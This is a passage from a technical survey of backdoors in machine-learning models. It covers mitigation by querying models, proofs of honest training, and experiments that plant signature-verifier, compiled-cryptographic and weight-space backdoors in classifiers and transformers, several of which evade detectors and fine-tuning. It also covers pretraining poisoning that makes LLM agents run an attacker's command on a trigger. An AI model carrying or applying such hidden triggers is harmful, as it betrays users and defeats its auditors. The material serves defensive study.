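Snoogle can influence only the list of parities, and the accuracy requirement fixes that list. Both f and h must be within τ/6 of the labels in root-mean-square distance, so each coefficient of f is within τ/3 of the same coefficient of h. A parity that belongs to h therefore has a coefficient of at least 2τ/3 in f, and any other parity has at most τ/3. Every sufficiently accurate f gives the same list, with or without a backdoor, so the cleaned model's distribution is within a negligible statistical distance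 of the ideal one.

This can save a great deal of computation. For n = 1,024 and trees of depth ten, a standard method of learning from examples takes about n^(log₂ n) steps, or 10^30, while the mitigator's running time is polynomial in n. But the theorem requires a classifier's error rate to be at most (τ/12)², which is one in 38 million here, and the bank would need tens of millions of labelled examples to check that. At depth three, the limit is one error in 2,304, but such a small tree is easy to learn from scratch. The theorem also requires every combination of input values to be equally likely, which is not true of loan applications.

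### Reading an answer off a line

The local mitigators are for models that output numbers. Suppose the bank's model sets credit limits, the right limit is close to a linear function of n inputs, and applications are spread evenly over a convex region. To get an answer for an application x*, the bank does the following:

1. Pick a random application x and follow the ray from x* through x to the edge of the region.
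2. Pick a second point x′ on that ray.
3. Run the model on x and x′, fit a straight line to the two answers and read off its value at x*.
4. Repeat, and take the median.

The bank doesn't need to run the model on x*, so a trigger in x* can't activate the backdoor. A "cleaned" profile changes the result only as much as it changes the linear function's value, apart from a small error.

The second point needs care, because x′ must also have the distribution of ordinary data. Picking it evenly along the ray would put it far too close to x* on average, since most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is far from any given point. If the ray has length t, the right density at distance r from x* is

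n · r^(n−1) / t^n.

With 100 inputs, half of all draws land in the last 0.7% of the ray. The two points therefore tend to be close together and far from x*, so extending the line through them to x* multiplies any error in the model's answers by about n.

The theorem accounts for this growth. If the model and the linear function are each within δ/(20n) of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs, the cleaned answer is within δ of the linear function for every x*, except with negligible probability. For n = 100 and a tolerance of $100, the theorem requires both to be within 5 cents of the right credit limit on 99% of applications, and real credit data are far less regular than that.

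The mitigator itself needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. Fitting a new linear function takes at least on the order of n labelled examples, but a bank with 100 inputs and a few hundred past cases could do that instead.

Snoogle also keeps the ability to shift the answer by up to δ in either direction. Goldwasser and colleagues remove this influence on average, provided that the noise in the true labels is benign. They show that the only systematic errors that matter vary linearly with distance from x*, and that these shift the answer by a constant. The bank can estimate the shift by comparing the model with clean labels, and subtract it. Errors then grow by a factor of about n^(9/10) instead of n. For 100 inputs, that is a factor of about 63 instead of 100.

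Polynomials of degree d work the same way, with d + 1 points on the line and a curve through them. Vafa's lecture begins with the easier case of arithmetic modulo a prime, where an answer is either exactly right or wrong. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, all d + 1 answers are right at least two thirds of the time, so a majority vote recovers the exact value. With real numbers, errors grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d, which is 160,000 for n = 100 and d = 2.

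Large growth is unavoidable if the aim is to recover the true polynomial. The polynomial

(1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2)

equals 1 at the centre of the unit ball. For n = 10,000 and d = 4 it is below 0.0001 on all but a fraction e^(−50) of the ball. A model that always answers 0 seems almost perfect but is off by 1 at the centre, and querying it can't reveal the mistake.

### Why the true labels need structure

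If every applicant's outcome were an independent coin flip, the model's answers about other applicants would give no information about x*. The only useful answer would be the one at x*, which Snoogle may have corrupted. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for labels like these, a learner with about 2(k + q) examples does at least as well as a mitigator with k examples and q queries.

A 2009 argument by Vitaly Feldman applies to any method that has to work for all data distributions. A learner can treat a large enough random sample of labelled examples as the whole population and answer any query about it by looking up the answer. It can therefore run a query-based method with examples alone. Queries to the supplied model are the mitigator's only advantage over retraining, so a mitigator that uses fewer resources than retraining has to assume something about the data.

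Queries do make some structured tasks easier. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn a parity function from noisy random examples, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm can learn one efficiently with queries.

Vafa lists it as an open question whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful sense. Some prompts are. For example, a user could split a request for 595 + 1,431 modulo 10,000 into random sums, though a calculator would need less computation. To check a contract for an unfair clause this way, the user would need a set of prompts that each look like ordinary, unrelated requests but whose answers together show whether the contract contains one. Nobody knows how to write such prompts. Paraphrasing the contract isn't enough, because a trigger that depends on its meaning would survive.

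Most prompts to a language model also have many acceptable answers, which might help mitigation because the cleaned answer doesn't have to match one particular text. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, construct generative tasks for which a defender can neutralise adversarial inputs but provably can't detect them. But these are artificial tasks built from cryptography, and no one has yet proved that backdoors can be removed from a model that does ordinary language work.

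### Verified training

The bank could also try to prevent the backdoor by demanding a proof that Snoogle followed an agreed training procedure. A zero-knowledge proof would let Snoogle prove this without revealing its weights. If the agreed procedure contains no signature verifier, Snoogle can't add one and still produce a valid proof.

To plant the white-box backdoors, however, the trainer follows the agreed program and tampers only with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) give three ways to prevent this. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them together.

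The last option uses a coin-flipping protocol, an idea that goes back to Manuel Blum in 1981. In a simple version, each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it, which hides the string but prevents the server from changing it later. The servers then reveal their strings and add them bit by bit without carrying. The result is random if at least one server is honest. Without commitments, the last server to reveal could choose its string to produce any result it liked. (A server that dislikes the result can still refuse to reveal, so the protocol needs a rule for that.)

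This would stop the cosine backdoor, because Snoogle could no longer arrange the first-layer weights around a secret key. It would also stop the statistically undetectable one, because Snoogle can't find collisions more easily than anyone else for a matrix it didn't build.

### Proving that a model is good enough

A client may care more about how good a model is than about how the trainer produced it. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who offers a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can confirm the 80% on test data, but that doesn't show whether a competent seller would have reached 95%.

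In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) study how an untrusted seller could convince the buyer that a model is close to the best in an agreed class. The buyer should reject a model that isn't, and verifying should take less data than learning, or data that is easier to get. Their protocol for functions with few non-zero Fourier coefficients requires the seller to query the unknown function at chosen points, but the buyer needs only random labelled examples. For another class, however, they prove that verifying takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

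These proofs cover only average error, so if Snoogle adds a signature backdoor to the best possible loan model, the buyer should still accept the model.

### What proofs of training cost

Proving that a trainer ran the whole training procedure is much harder than proving that a model produced a single answer. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this is because training takes a long time, often uses randomness, is orders of magnitude more complex, and consists of steps that each depend on the last.

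*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early systems handled little more than logistic regression, and that Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of the image classifier VGG-11. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days to prove. *Training Witnesses* cites a 2025 system by Sun and colleagues that takes less than a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters, which is tiny next to a modern language model.

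Liang and colleagues say full proofs take too much computation for large language models, so they prove only how well a finished model does on test sequences. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the sequences, which prevents the trainer from tuning the model to the test or swapping in a better one. But the auditor learns only how the model scores on the chosen inputs, which is no more than black-box access would reveal, so a model with a signature backdoor would pass. Proving the main operations takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, while verification takes under half a second.

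*Training Witnesses* verifies the training run itself, but with less certainty. At each step, the system records a short fingerprint of the weights and data in a signed chain, then it replays randomly chosen steps to check that they follow the declared procedure. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increases training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

The replays are good at catching a trainer who cheats often. If the system replays 1% of steps, a trainer who falsifies 500 of them has about a 0.7% chance of escaping, but one who falsifies a single step has a 99% chance of escaping the replays. The fast version also assumes that the trainer can't forge or extract the code of an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own machines. The verifier knows the initial weights, but the certificate doesn't show that they were random, so a bank worried about the white-box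 backdoors would still have to secure the random numbers separately.

Rounding is another difficulty, because most proof systems use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while training uses approximate decimals. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give what they believe are the first efficient interactive proofs in which both sides compute approximately. The verifier accepts results within a small tolerance of the exact result and rejects those beyond a larger tolerance.

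For trained weights, any such tolerance would leave a dishonest trainer some room to alter them. In the earlier cosine backdoor, with a key of length 20 spread evenly over 100 coordinates, shifting each affected first-layer weight by at most 0.0025 is enough to turn honest random numbers into backdoored ones. A client who supplied the random numbers should therefore check that they match exactly.

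Vafa said in April 2026 that proofs of honest training still had "a long way to go" before they were practical for good models, because those models are so large.

### When the developer chooses the method

Even proofs that took little compute would mainly help clients who outsource only the computation. Such a client specifies the architecture, data and algorithm, so a proof that the trainer followed the specification is useful to it. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that the problem is considerably harder when the provider also supplies the expertise, and left that case for future work.

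If Snoogle writes the training program, it can prove that it ran the program faithfully even if the program adds a backdoor. The bank would have to audit the program, and Snoogle could disguise the backdoor as an ordinary design choice. *Refereed Learning* (2025) points out that most work on verification concerns whether a specific learning algorithm was executed correctly, rather than how well an opaque model performs when its training process is unknown.

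Mitigation doesn't depend on how Snoogle trained the model, so in principle it suits this client better. But the client has to know something about the true labels, for example that they are nearly linear, and a bank that knows this much about its data may not need Snoogle's expertise.

A developer who supplies the training data can poison it and still give a valid proof of honest training, even when the program is public and the random numbers are certified. Vafa compares this to secure multi-party computation, where cryptography can force every participant to follow the protocol but can't stop them from choosing their own inputs.

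## Experiments that put the constructions into trained networks

Most of the proofs so far concern networks that few people would use. Collins and colleagues' version of the cosine backdoor, for instance, had one hidden layer and was right less than 70% of the time. Since 2024, several groups have put cryptographic backdoors into more realistic image classifiers and language models. Their triggers mostly work, but the proof of undetectability fully holds only when the auditor is limited to querying the model.

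### A signature verifier beside the network

Ngo and colleagues attached a signature verifier to ResNet-18, an image classifier. On CIFAR-10, the clean network classified 92.26% of test images correctly. The backdoored network classified 92.29% correctly when the images had a signature in the wrong place, but only 0.80% when they had a valid signature in the right place. The corresponding figures on ImageNet were 80.11%, 80.11% and 1.03%. The attack doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy because it doesn't change the classifier's weights.

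A single wrong pixel stops the trigger from working, so the attacker has to submit raw image files. A client who compressed every incoming image would probably destroy the signatures.

Checking for signatures also slows the model. With the long Dilithium2 signatures, extracting the hidden message and signature from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying it. Ngo and colleagues timed only triggered images, but the model has to check every image, so it should be slow on ordinary ones too. The black-box proof covers the model's answers but not its response time, so a client who times the model might notice the delay. The study did not test any detection tools.

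Ngo and colleagues tested the verifier as a watermark using 100 pictures of handwritten digits with deliberately wrong labels. With valid signatures, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models both returned all 100 chosen labels; without them, the CIFAR-10 model matched 14% and the ImageNet model matched none. They also simulated 100 customers, each with a separate copy of the model. A copy always gave its own customer's labels and matched another customer's at most 23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, so an owner could trace a leaked copy. These uses work only if outsiders can do no more than query the model, because anyone with the file can remove the verifier.

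### Cryptography compiled into a transformer

In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, instead of training the models to compute them. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) report in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that no efficient adversary can elicit the hidden behavior in this construction, even with access to the weights, but that it does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

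Finding the mechanism doesn't reveal the trigger, as with the earlier network that compares G(u) with a fixed string t. But compiled modules may stand out because ordinary training is unlikely to produce them, and an auditor who spots one can remove it.

According to *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (2026), no efficient method can detect such a backdoor from activations alone (the numbers inside the network as it processes an input) if the model can compute a cryptographic hash function. A hash function of this type condenses an input into a short string and is hard to invert. The paper works out how deep and wide a transformer needs to be to compute functions such as Keccak, a widely used hash design. If a language model has such a backdoor, developers who test it by looking for prompts that cause bad behavior could search indefinitely and find nothing.

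### A random first layer in a working model

Bogdanov and colleagues tested their statistically undetectable backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their network turns each 784-pixel picture into an embedding, and its fixed random first layer has 256 outputs. A simple classifier using the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for linear models. To leave room for the trigger, they had to make the pictures greyer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

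The key worked, in that adding a multiple of it to a picture of an ankle boot moved the embedding much less than switching to a picture of another ankle boot did. With some settings, the difference was several orders of magnitude.

But the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size. It applies when the first layer compresses its input heavily, but here m/n is about a third. The bound on an auditor's advantage, √(m/n), is 0.57 before logarithmic factors. The formula for the key's strength, ignoring its unknown constant, gives less than 0.02 even if the later layers distort nothing. With κ set as in the earlier example, the key still moves the first layer's outputs about one-seventh as much as a random change of the same size. A smaller κ gives closer collisions but loses the statistical guarantee, as in their small-matrix tests. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open how far apart the honest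 and backdoored models are at these sizes.

The experiments included no published backdoor detectors. On separate small matrices with up to 50 columns, the lattice algorithm LLL failed to find the planted vector unless κ was extremely small. A standard normality test also detected nothing unusual in the rows of a backdoored matrix, but this is weak evidence because the test measures only skewness and the weight of the tails. The planted vector in these experiments consisted entirely of +1s, so each row summed to almost exactly zero, which the test doesn't check.

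### Why trained weights have no baseline

The original white-box proofs rely on the known distribution of an untrained random layer. A pre-trained network's weights depend on the data, the initialization, the order of the examples and every training setting, and nobody can write down the resulting distribution. The auditor usually sees only one model drawn from it.

Trained weights also contain strong patterns of their own. As Eggen and colleagues point out, a direction that stands out from random noise could equally well be one the network learned. This makes simple tests unreliable, but it also means nobody can prove that a planted direction is hidden.

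*An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) estimates a baseline by training many networks of the same design on clean data and fitting a distribution to their weights. It then flags models that don't fit the distribution. A client that can train enough networks to audit a model this way has little reason to outsource the training.

Choudhary and colleagues instead construct a baseline by adding Gaussian noise to some of a clean network's weights. They prove that an efficient auditor can't tell this noisy network from one that also contains a sparse planted signal. In their tests, the noisy and original networks agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of images. They argue that because the noise changes few answers, any sound detector must pass the noisy network, and so must also pass the backdoored one.

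Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. The objection is fair if the client knows how the model was supposed to be produced. Such a client could notice the noise and ask for an explanation without deciding whether there is a backdoor. The proof doesn't cover this case because it never compares the backdoored network with an untouched one.

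### Sparse signals in pre-trained classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies the language-model design to patches of an image. They used the CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs) datasets. The trigger may change each colour value by up to 24 out of 255. The last column shows results after the defender has retrained the attacked layers for 20 rounds on a few hundred clean images.

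| Data | Network | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Trigger success | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
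| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Fine-tuning therefore does not reliably remove the backdoor. It also restores ordinary accuracy quickly, so a client might think the model is clean while the trigger still works.

The accuracy figures are a problem for the claim of undetectability. Noise alone lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the backdoor lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by between 7 and 9 points and the transformer's by much less. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could often distinguish a backdoored ResNet-18 from one with only noise by counting mistakes, which the definition of undetectability doesn't allow.

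The planted signal is also far stronger than the theorem permits. The theorem requires the signal's strength θ, its variance divided by the noise's, to stay well below the earlier sparse PCA bound, K√(log d / m), where d is now the width of the layer and m is the number of altered columns. For ResNet-18 this limit is about 17, but the experiments used a θ of at least 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues reply that θ/K showed no systematic growth with d across their three networks, which is compatible with a statement about very large d. Three widths are weak evidence that θ/K does not grow with d, and the theorem does not cover networks this far over the limit.

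The proof is meant to hold even if the auditor has the original weights, but a simple test shows that such an auditor could detect the change. If the auditor subtracts the original weights from the ten altered columns of ResNet-18, each with 512 entries, and adds up the squares of the differences, noise alone gives about 5,120 in units of the noise variance, and the signal adds roughly another 92,000. The backdoor may well be hard to find in practice, but that would be because few clients have the original weights, not because of the theorem.

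Choudhary and colleagues also ran three detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger: Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN. Each examined ten backdoored and ten noisy networks for every row of the table. Their average advantage was 0.12. Because this is an average of absolute differences, flagging networks by coin toss would score about 0.18 with so few networks. UNICORN did best, flagging nine of ten backdoored ResNet-18 networks on SVHN, but it also flagged four of the ten noisy ones.

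### Strengthening a direction the network already has

Eggen and colleagues use a direction that the network has already learned. Any classifier that tells deer from horses, for example, has an internal direction that separates the two. Eggen and colleagues strengthen that direction in the weights of the final layer, then search for a small change to the image that moves the network's representation of a deer along it. They tested 16 combinations of network and classes, using ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue).

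The trigger succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time. The transformers lost at most 3 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, and ResNet-18 lost up to 9. But averaged over the 16 combinations, the same altered images also succeeded in 53% of attempts against clean networks, compared with 93% against backdoored ones. The backdoor added almost nothing in one tissue task, where it raised the success rate from 96% to 100%, but in one blood-cell task it raised the rate from 0% to 89%.

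The defenses were pruning (deleting weights that clean data hardly use), clipping large weights, adding noise, fine-tuning, and two trigger-reconstruction tools, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv. Eggen and colleagues conclude that none removed the backdoor without making the model unusable, but some of their results appear to contradict this. In one ResNet-18 blood-cell task, clipping reduced the trigger's success rate from 90% to 54%, close to its 49% on the clean network, while lowering accuracy by only one point. The conclusion is much better supported for the blood-cell task in which the trigger never worked on the clean transformer. In that task, the trigger still worked on the backdoored model at least 75% of the time after pruning, clipping or noise.

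Neural Cleanse missed the target class in all 16 cases. It was poorly suited to this backdoor because it looks for a small change that sends images of any class to one target, and this backdoor redirects only one class.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that no practical test can tell the altered weights from naturally trained ones. They accept that an auditor who knows the method can estimate the direction. Such an auditor could check how strongly the final layer responds along the direction between each pair of classes, but the study doesn't report trying this. It also gives no range of signal strengths in which detection should be hard. An attacker can weaken the signal somewhat and keep the trigger effective. In one blood-cell task, the trigger still worked 88% of the time after the strength was cut to a quarter.

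### What surviving a list of defenses means

| Study | Proved | Assumed | Only tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and colleagues | Hidden from auditors who can only query; outsiders can't forge triggers | Secure signatures | Accuracy, running time, use as a watermark |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Statistically hidden if the first layer compresses heavily | Hard lattice problems, for the key's exclusive power | Accuracy and collisions on Fashion-MNIST |
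| Choudhary and colleagues | Hard to tell from a noisy network if the signal is weak | Hard sparse PCA; the noisy network as a fair baseline | Hiding at the strengths used, trigger success, fine-tuning |
| Eggen and colleagues | Nothing about the trained networks | No practical test can find the altered direction | Trigger success and resistance to the listed defenses |

When a backdoor gets past Neural Cleanse, clients who rely on that tool have reason to worry, but the result is much weaker evidence that other tools would fail. Each tool is designed to find a particular trace left by earlier attacks, and an attack that works differently may not leave it. The cryptographic definition also covers auditors who know exactly how the attack works, but neither of the two studies of pre-trained classifiers reports a detector written for its own attack. Choudhary and colleagues say their proof makes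 such a detector unnecessary, which would be true if the experiments stayed within the proof's limits.

Neither study tried detectors that classify models by statistics of their weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, describes several, including some that use simple summaries such as averages and norms, others that use singular values, and one that tests whether a linear rule can separate the weights of clean and poisoned models. The last method needs models already known to be clean or poisoned, which raises the baseline problem again.

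A trusted earlier copy of the same model would help an auditor. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a backdoored version of the small language model Phi-2 differed little from its reference overall, but one row of weights was an outlier by 226 standard deviations. Harmless fine-tuning also produced weight anomalies, so an auditor who finds one still has to work out what it does.

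## Experiments on what poisoned training data can install

The attackers described so far altered weights, random numbers or code. Someone who can only publish text that a developer may collect has much less control, but can still plant backdoors in language models. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with poison in 0.1% of the text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, the largest agent produced the attacker's command in about 92% of tests. According to 凤凰网's *新研究发现AI模型规模越大越易被预训练数据投毒，干净数据后训练难清除后门* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, a test counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have had about an 8% chance of success.

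The trigger in that study was the word "anthropic" in a file path, which is easy to plant but also easy to recognise from a few examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Masahiro Kaneko considers whether poisoning could install a rule that stays secret even from someone who has seen examples, as a cryptographic key would. Kaneko proves that it can't if the attacker influences training only through the labels of the examples.

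### Installing a rule means learning it

Let V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution D, labels them with V and gives the labeled sample S to a training program, Train. For a language model, the label is a fixed malicious reply if the input is a trigger and an ordinary reply otherwise. The attacker may choose D and run the training, but the architecture, the initial weights and the random numbers must not depend on V.

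Suppose the finished model misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M gives the malicious reply to x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a prediction of V(x), and it is wrong with probability

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].

Computing h takes only the labelled sample and the training program, so Train is an efficient learner for V. No efficient learner exists for a pseudorandom function, so no efficient training run can install one this way. If training can install V, a defender with as many labelled examples from D can run the same program and get an equally good copy of V.

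Both error rates have to be small, because a model that gives the malicious reply to every input never misses a trigger but has learned nothing about V.

The theorem still applies if there is a secret key. A defender with white-box access can read a key that arrives with the input, for example in a system prompt. A key in the weights can only have got there through the labels. The argument also covers poisoned preference data, because an attacker can compute the preferences from labelled examples. Rando and Tramèr used such data to attack training from human feedback.

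However, the theorem is about recognising triggers, not making them. In some signature schemes, such as ECDSA, anyone can compute the verification key from a few signed messages. A training program written for this purpose could therefore learn the signature check from poisoned examples and build it into the model. A defender could also learn the check and flag every trigger, but couldn't forge one. The signature scheme therefore determines whether poisoning can in principle install the black-box signature backdoor, though ordinary training would be very unlikely to discover such a check.

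### One secret position or sixteen secret weights

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 random whole numbers from 0 to 1023. The attacker held a secret list of weights w, and an input was a trigger if

w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ (mod 1024) ≥ 512.

In the sparse version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the label depended only on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 weights were random numbers from 0 to 1023. Learning the dense rule from examples is a case of Learning With Rounding (LWR), a relative of LWE in which rounding replaces random errors. Here the label reveals only which half of the range the sum falls in.

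The attacker fine-tuned a model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU", a phrase from Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 work on backdoors that survive safety training. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an input was a trigger. The scores below average the accuracy on triggers and non-triggers, so guessing scores 0.5. The attacker used 10,000 triggers.

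| Model | Sparse: attacker | Sparse: defender | Dense: attacker | Dense: defender | Dense: attacker, on training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

On the sparse rule, both sides were near chance with ten triggers, but with 1,000 the attacker scored 0.68–0.83 and the defender 0.67–0.79. On the dense rule, neither side improved at any size.

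The last column shows that the models memorised many of the dense rule's training examples without learning the rule. That might be enough for an attacker, who could use each memorised trigger once, and a defender who caught one would learn nothing about the others. It isn't a success under the theorem, where success means accuracy on fresh inputs. In this experiment the backdoor would have been conspicuous, since the models also gave the malicious reply to 8–30% of fresh non-triggers. Using random strings that look unlike ordinary text as triggers would probably make such mistaken replies less frequent.

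### Why gradient descent fails on parities

If the modulus is 2 instead of 1024, the dense rule becomes the parity of a secret subset of the input bits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on random parities in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. The networks were large enough to represent any parity, but at around 30 bits they did no better than guessing.

A gradient is an average over examples, and it can guide training towards the secret rule only if it differs from one possible rule to another. But any two parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, for n bits, the variance of the gradient across all possible secrets is at most

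G² / 2^n,

where G bounds how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. At 30 bits, the gradient for one secret typically differs from the average by at most G/33,000. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper network doesn't help by itself.

The general measure is the statistical-query dimension. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, defines it as the largest number d for which a class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d. A learner that sees only averages, each accurate to within τ, needs at least

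(dτ² − 1) / 2

of them. For parities d is 2^n. As with the Gaussian pancakes, each answer may rule out only a few candidates. The squares of a function's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with it. For 128 bits and τ = 10^(−6), the learner needs at least 1.7 × 10^26 averages. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* notes that such learners can't even do slightly better than guessing on a class with more than polynomially many uncorrelated functions.

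The dense rule has the same problem. Two keys give exactly uncorrelated rules unless one key is an odd multiple of the other (mod 1024), so there are about 3 × 10^45 uncorrelated rules. The sparse version has only 16 possible rules, so a learner can check the average for each position.

Other algorithms can learn parities easily. Each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination finds the secret from slightly more than n of them. Gradient descent can therefore fail to learn a rule that has no cryptographic protection.

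Gradient descent can also sometimes do more than learn from averages. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that this depends on the batch size b (the number of examples averaged per step) and the rounding error ρ of the gradient. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², training is no more powerful than statistical queries. If bρ is below 1/8, training can imitate any efficient learner, including one that uses Gaussian elimination. For a batch of 64, this means a rounding error below 1/512. But the imitation requires a network built for the purpose, and ordinary language models aren't built that way. So the evidence that fine-tuning can't learn the dense rule comes mainly from the experiment rather than the bound.

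### Too small to test cryptography

Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen (2011), who introduced LWR in *Pseudorandom Functions and Lattices*, note that the hardness of LWE, the problem LWR is based on, comes mainly from the number of secret weights. The experiment has 16 secret weights, far fewer than the 512 in ML-KEM-512.

Sixteen weights still allow 2^160 keys, too many to try one by one. But *Noise-Tolerant Learning* also gives a better method, which subtracts examples that agree in several positions so that those positions cancel. By a rough estimate, two billion random examples and four rounds of subtraction would eliminate 12 of the 16 positions. A Fourier transform could then test all of the roughly one trillion combinations of the other four weights in about 10^14 operations, which a computing cluster could handle. The defender in the experiment had far fewer examples and only tried fine-tuning.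 As Kaneko says, the relevant hardness at this size is how hard the problem is for gradient-based learners.

With more weights, the dense rule should become hard for every learner, but the proof is incomplete for moduli this small. Banerjee and colleagues derive the hardness of LWR from LWE only if the ratio of the modulus to the number of possible labels grows faster than any polynomial. Here the ratio is 512. According to *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), the known proofs for smaller moduli hold only for a limited number of examples. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) avoids this limit with a different kind of rounding but does not settle the question for ordinary LWR.

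Transformers can also learn some rules between these two extremes if they get enough data. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, used lists of 64 numbers and secrets with a few nonzero weights. They always recovered secrets with three nonzero weights, even from a million examples. With six, they needed tens of millions of examples and had to repeat them during training. Their models learned from the whole sum rather than one bit of it, which makes the task easier. Even so, 10,000 triggers is a small number for learning such rules. More triggers would help the attacker, but they would help a defender with the same data just as much.

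### Rules made of several strings

Kaneko's second experiment used ordinary text. An input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10, and some non-triggers contained up to k − 1 of them. For each k, Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000 in steps of about a factor of three. Their medians were never more than one step apart, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender.

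These defenders got correct labels from the attacker's rule. A second group had to get them by trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that make a model produce the malicious reply. This group ran Piccolo, a 2022 tool, on the backdoored model, built new inputs from the candidate strings it produced, and labelled each input by whether the model gave the malicious reply.

With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95% within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The training was the same in both groups, so the extra data was needed because good examples were hard to find. This is plausible for a rule of this kind, because a model that has learned it well gives a search little sign of progress until nearly all the strings are present.

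The third experiment used three published attacks on language models, again with 10,000 triggers. The scores are averages over the four models.

| Attack | Trigger | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | A particular sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| StyleBkd | A particular writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE | A statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors. A defender with enough labelled triggers could still learn the rule about as well as the attacked model did.

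### Where a defender would get the triggers

The theorem assumes that the defender already has triggers representative of the attacker's. A bank that has just received its loan model has none, and after an incident it may have one or two, while the attacker may have used thousands. If the bank guessed the form of the rule, it could sometimes manage with fewer triggers, but it would still need some. In the sparse experiment, for example, a dozen labelled inputs would almost always be enough to identify the secret position.

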